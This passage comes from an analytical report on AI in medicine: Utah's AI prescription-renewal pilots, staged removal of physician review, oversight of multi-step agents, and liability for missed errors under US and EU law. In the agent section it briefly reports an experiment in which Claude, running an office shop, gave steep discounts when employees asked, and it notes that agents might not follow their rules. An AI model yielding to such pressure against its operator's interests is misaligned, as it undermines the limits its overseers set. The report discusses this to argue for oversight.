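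Patients may also see their doctors less often. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. A patient who comes for blood pressure tablets may also get an appointment for a cancer screening she has missed. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting how many times the AI can renew a drug before the patient sees a clinician, in person or remotely. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

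In its May memo, the state responded to some of the medical objections. It considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. It acknowledged that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it argued that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew drugs without much more information, and that a strict rule would shut out some of the 22 percent of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. It decided that Doctronic should recommend that patients share their record or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

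The strict rule would probably have excluded fewer people than the memo suggests, because it accepted a video appointment, paid for by Doctronic, in place of the record. A patient without a doctor could have qualified by taking one call.

For certain blood thinners, the memo proposed asking about bleeding before every renewal and requiring current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and physician review twice a year after that. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state has since done so and set up a joint working group with the board.

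### The FDA's position

A state waiver cannot override federal law. The FDA's exclusion for decision support covers software that advises health professionals, so it is unlikely to cover software that issues a prescription renewal itself. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the FDA says it has not authorised any AI chatbots but has signalled a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

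IDx-DR's maker had to test its software on the task it would perform before selling it. Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases. Diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for three years. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals first. The state could reply that a physician checks every renewal in phase one, so it can collect that data without letting the AI act alone. That is a reasonable way to begin, provided the state is willing to stop if the results are poor.

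### Later pilots

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers a narrower group of drugs for mental illness, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI may renew existing prescriptions but may not handle antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled substances. It must transfer the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

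Physicians must also agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91 percent would have failed both stages, as would its more generous figure of 97 percent. But a system that is not good enough can still pass a short test. If physicians would agree with Legion's AI 97 percent of the time in the long run, it would still have about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage.

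In October 2026, Utah added three pilots. Nolla Health's AI can issue a first prescription, for acne, while Doctronic's and Legion's can only renew existing ones. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla's AI uses photographs of the face and clinical information to choose from treatments approved in advance. It prescribes only creams and other drugs applied to the skin, and only for adults whose acne is not severe. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued, and after that checks a weekly sample.

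August AI plans to authorise routine renewals, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. Both could eventually operate without human review of each case, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). Utah has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

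Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients, so even if the AI made no serious errors in that stage, its true serious error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. That rate is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner, because most mistakes with the cream would cause irritation or delay better treatment. The main danger is that the AI could mistake another condition for acne.

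### Removing review in stages or keeping it

**Access.** Patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for a first appointment with a doctor, while software could renew a prescription in minutes. If a physician checked each renewal within a few hours, patients would still avoid most of that wait. Review would restrict access mainly when requests exceeded what the available physicians could handle, or when someone ran out of tablets at night.

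Suppose a physician's time costs $150 an hour and reviewing a prescription renewal takes two minutes. Each review then costs $5, so reviewing 100,000 renewals would cost $500,000. Reviewing a 5–10 percent sample would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The difference could decide whether a company can offer a low-priced service. Nolla's prices, for example, start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

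Doctronic's early results give some idea of how removing prior review would affect patient safety. In about 3 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available. At that rate, 100,000 recommended renewals would include about 3,000 such cases. Most would probably do little harm, and the company may improve the system. But some patients would miss a blood test that they needed and that a physician would have requested.

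Permanent review would not guarantee that physicians caught those cases. Their attention may fade when errors are rare, and if the AI is very accurate, their corrections could do more harm than good. Removing review in stages avoids paying for reviews that have become a formality, but it relies on using early cases to predict errors that may appear only after thousands of renewals.

When to remove physician review should depend on the drug. Removing it gradually seems reasonable for acne creams and antihistamines, where errors are usually mild and easy to reverse. A mistake with blood thinners can kill, and a few hundred cases involving a mix of drugs provide almost no evidence about their safety, so a physician should keep checking these prescriptions until there are enough results for blood thinners alone. The state should also decide in advance which results would restore full review.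 Its agreement with Doctronic allows it to cancel the pilot at any time but doesn't specify an error rate that would return the pilot to an earlier phase.

### When an AI agent takes many steps

A prescription renewal is a single decision that a physician can approve or reject. But an AI agent takes many steps toward a goal, using other software and choosing each action as it goes. Fierce Healthcare reports that the US health department's research agency has a programme to develop such agents for managing cardiovascular disease.

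An AI agent that manages high blood pressure might read home measurements, order tests, adjust doses and message patients. If it takes 40 actions a month for each of 500 patients, a physician who must approve every action has 20,000 to review each month. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job, and the agent would have to wait for her at every step.

Reviewing each action separately could also miss harm that builds up over several actions. The agent might raise an 80-year-old patient's dose of one drug in March, add a second drug in April and raise the second drug's dose in May. Each change could follow the guidelines, yet by June she might faint when she stands up. A monthly audit might not reveal the pattern until after she had fallen.

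Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should therefore set an agent's limits before it acts, then inspect what it did and revise them. They call these instructions a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. For the blood pressure agent, it might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Lower the patient's blood pressure without making her dizzy |
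| Boundaries on what it may do | Adjust two named drugs within set doses, and start no others |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Avoiding a fall matters more than reaching the target quickly |
| Triggers for calling a human | A very low reading, a second dose change within four weeks, or a patient who stops replying |

The rule about a second dose change would bring in a physician in April or May, before the patient fainted. But the agent might not follow the rules, so Baum and colleagues also want restrictions that work whatever the agent tries to do. For example, the prescribing system could reject any order for a drug other than the two the agent may use.

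They intend limits set in advance to supplement human intervention during use, since the triggers determine when a person must step in. Their argument is philosophical and includes no experiment showing that such limits protect patients. Inspection also takes time, but a physician who examines 30 complete patient histories a month could learn more about gradual harm than she would from thousands of separate approvals.

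*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act fits AI agents poorly because it assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, while agents can adapt and act across many settings. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A patient might similarly persuade a medical agent to approve an early prescription refill, which is a good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the agent.

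Utah's drug list shows why people have to keep revising limits set in advance. Clinical experts reviewed the list before the Doctronic pilot began and had several risky drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on until members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs of its kind.

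## Who is liable when the overseer misses an error?

An injured patient can sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software, but the company is usually the hardest to hold liable. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that health care providers in most US states remain liable when they use an AI tool and something goes wrong. A new EU law makes it much easier to sue the company, but only over products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

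Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness in one arm. A clot-dissolving drug could help him if a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, but it will make any bleeding worse. The head CT software flags no bleeding, and the radiologist glances at the images, agrees and signs a report of no bleeding. The emergency doctor gives the drug, which enlarges a small bleed that the software and the radiologist both missed, and the man permanently loses the ability to walk.

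### The claim against the radiologist

The man would sue the radiologist for negligence. He would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that her conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury (Mello and Guha, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, 2024). She clearly owed him a duty, because she read his scan. Causation is fairly clear too, since a report of bleeding would have stopped the emergency doctor from giving the drug. The dispute would be about the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done.

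In English law, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies this test to a doctor who relies on a tool that has failed to flag a brain tumour. If a national body has endorsed the tool, relying on it will normally count as reasonable. But the doctor must still heed the limitations in the manual and weigh the other evidence about her patient. Using software that sorts scans does not excuse her for missing something subtle.

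The radiologist's liability therefore depends largely on how visible the bleed was. If it was obvious, the software's mistake would hardly help her defence, and if most competent radiologists would have missed it, she was probably not negligent. The hardest case is a bleed that most radiologists would notice unaided but overlook when the software marks nothing, as happened with many cancers in the British mammogram study. An expert witness who already knows the outcome will probably find the bleed easily. It is unsettled whether a competent radiologist would resist automation bias. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that the profession has not yet developed standards for using AI.

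Her legal position would be worse if she had suspected a bleed but changed her mind because the software didn't flag one. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* discusses this situation in Japan, where the health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician. If her department recorded first impressions, the patient's lawyer could show that she had correctly suspected a bleed before she saw the software's result.

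### The hospital and the software company

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so the patient could usually sue the hospital for the radiologist's mistake, though this is harder if she is an independent contractor. He could also sue the hospital for its own mistakes. Mello and Guha cite a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of harming them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. A hospital could face a similar claim if it installed a new scanner, saw the number of flags from its CT software drop sharply, and did nothing.

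In Europe, the hospital's duties under the AI Act could strengthen such a claim once they apply. Berz gives the example of Germany, where breaking a law that protects patients can itself be grounds for damages. She also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that did not keep records it should have. The AI Act generally requires hospitals to keep logs for only six months, and a patient with a brain injury may not sue until much later, so a hospital might obey the Act and still have deleted its best evidence.

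The claim against the company is hard to win in the United States. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it is not a tangible object. Most states also require the patient to show that a safer design was reasonably possible. To do that, he has to show how and why the software missed his bleed, not just that it did, which is difficult when even experts can't fully explain the model's output. For some devices, FDA authorisation blocks claims in state courts.

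Few court decisions offer guidance on liability. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and found 51 relevant decisions about physical injuries from software, including software outside health care. Few of those involved AI. In June 2026, Mello said the courts had not worked out whether AI companies are liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). People are now suing chatbot companies directly. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes one such case, *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a court has grouped with other ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco.

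The closest precedent is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 case from Alabama. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence left the final decision to physicians. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that such contracts can be a useful defence. A clause requiring a doctor to review every result may protect the company even if the doctor has little chance of catching the program's errors.

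### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can absorb the blame for accidents over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. But while a crumple zone protects the driver, this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. After the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error", although the control room had given the operators misleading information and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that blaming them drew attention away from everyone else's mistakes.

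Whether the radiologist is in a moral crumple zone depends on what she could have done.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| The bleed was plain, and she had time but barely looked | Radiologist | Negligence by the radiologist |
| The hospital's schedule left her 20 seconds per scan | Hospital | Negligence by the hospital |
| The company knew its software missed bleeds on thick image slices but did not warn users | Company | Product liability |
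| Most competent radiologists would have missed the bleed, and the software performed as described | Possibly nobody | Perhaps none |

Elish's idea fits the rushed radiologist and the one the company failed to warn, if either takes all the blame, but not the radiologist who had time and barely looked. She had no control over how the software worked, but she had the images and could have reported the bleed without anyone's permission.

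The usual reply to Elish is that a professional who signs a report must remain answerable for it. The emergency doctor gave the drug because a radiologist had signed the report, and he couldn't know how carefully she had looked. If the software's mistake excused her, she would also have less reason to look carefully next time. Berz agrees that the clinician should stay legally accountable but would shift part of the burden to those who design, approve and endorse the tool. The usual reply is a good reason to hold the radiologist liable for carelessness, but it doesn't justify making her the only one who pays. It is also a weak argument when her employer made careful reading impossible.

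### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product. An injured patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

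A single missed bleed would not necessarily meet that test, because nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The Moscow tools missed about 4 percent of bleeds. But courts must consider the product's instructions and its foreseeable use. The patient would have a stronger case if the company had hidden a known weakness, or if it could have foreseen that radiologists would treat unmarked scans as clear and had done nothing about it.

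The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose it, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. After August 2028, a company that ignored the AI Act's oversight requirements might therefore have to prove that its software was not defective.

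The most important change for overseen AI is that a third party's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient. If defective software and a careless radiologist together caused the injury, the patient could recover all his compensation from the company, which might then reclaim part of it from the hospital or radiologist under national law. The company also can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, so a licence like the one in the Alabama case would not block his claim. A hospital that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same liability.

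The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people with claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal. The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the man with the brain bleed. Berz reports that the proposal treated cases where a clinician acts on AI advice as posing no special difficulty, a view she rejects. The man can still sue the radiologist and the hospital for negligence under national law.

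### What mock jurors think

In the United States, a jury may have to decide whether a radiologist met the standard of care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people written malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

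| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist in the opening example agreed with the AI, so she would face about the same risk as if she had worked without it. The six-point difference could easily be chance. The "AI penalty" applies to a radiologist who misses a bleed that the software has marked. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a second case, about a missed lung cancer, in which 79 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate.

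*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same group, which tested whether the way a radiologist works affects the penalty. All 282 participants read about a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when she had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The experiment did not test a case in which the AI also missed the bleed.

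Disagreeing with AI also counts against doctors who choose treatments. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how reasonable a doctor had been after a chemotherapy dose harmed a patient. Among 1,202 American adults, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if she had rejected the AI's advice. For a nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. With either dose, the doctor scored about 0.4 points higher when she agreed with the AI. German physicians, who serve as the experts German courts rely on, also rated a doctor lower for rejecting standard advice from the AI.

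These were short written cases, with no competing expert witnesses and no jury debate. Most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. But lawyers presumably base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes could still matter.

### How fear of blame could distort care

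A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may face a lawsuit in which the software's flag is used as evidence against her. In a department where 28 percent of flags are correct, if she ordered a second scan after every false alarm to protect herself, 72 patients per 100 flags would have an unnecessary scan, with extra radiation, cost and worry.

The same fear could make her treat a scan as clear because the software has not marked it. If she reports a faint bleed that isn't there, a patient with a clot may not get the drug he needs, and the software's correct result becomes evidence against her. If she agrees with the software and both are wrong, the mock juries suggest that she is no more likely to be found liable than if she had worked alone. Agreeing is therefore often the safest choice for her, although patients need her to disagree when the software is wrong.

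Some of the penalty for dismissing a correct AI flag is fair, because the flag showed the radiologist where to look. The experiments measured jurors' opinions, so they can't show how often doctors practise this way. Telling jurors the AI's error rate seems a sensible remedy, since it helps them judge whether dismissing a flag was reasonable. Reading each scan twice may also protect the radiologist, but many departments don't have the time.

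### Matching liability to control

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. In November 2026, the AMA went further and called for laws protecting physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for errors caused by tools they require doctors to use (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

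How much this would protect the radiologist depends on what "as intended" means. If the manual tells her to read every scan herself, a glance is not the intended use, so she would stay liable. If it only tells her to "review the results", the law could protect her for doing almost nothing. A better rule would protect her only if she had the time and information to check the result and made a reasonable effort to do so.

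Hospitals and developers can also divide the cost by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in the software's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. In 2024 they thought hospitals had the bargaining power to get these terms, because many developers were competing for their business. Hospitals may no longer have that power when buying the most advanced systems. Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

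**Manufacturer responsibility for autonomous functions.** When software acts without anyone's approval, its maker could be held liable for the result, as a clinician would be. The CT company would then be liable if its software wrongly moved an urgent scan down the queue, and the radiologist would be liable for any error in reading it. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, already accepts liability for injuries its system causes. The rule is harder to apply when several parties contribute to the harm, for example if the software delayed the scan by ten minutes and a staff shortage extended the delay to two hours.

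Utah has not adopted such a rule for its prescription pilots, although Anderson says the state is considering shared liability. The Utah Department of Commerce says its agreement with Legion Health suspends some licensing enforcement but does not waive any liability or legal remedy if a patient is harmed. Patients can therefore still sue, but the agreement does not settle who would be liable. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but in the pilots' later stages a prescription may be issued before any doctor has seen the case. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system, according to Stanford Law School, and it is unclear whether a court would enforce them.

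**Insurance.** Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance for its AI, and the AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry enough cover. Insurance can ensure there is money to pay an injured patient, which matters if the company is small. But a liability policy normally pays only what the company legally owes, so it may do little for a patient if the company's terms of service let it escape liability.

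Insurers will also struggle to set a fair price while claims are rare, because the first few hundred reviewed renewals are too few to show how common serious errors are. Before offering cover, they could ask for better evidence, such as the share of planted errors that a hospital's reviewers catch. Lower premiums for good results would give hospitals a financial reason to test whether their oversight works.
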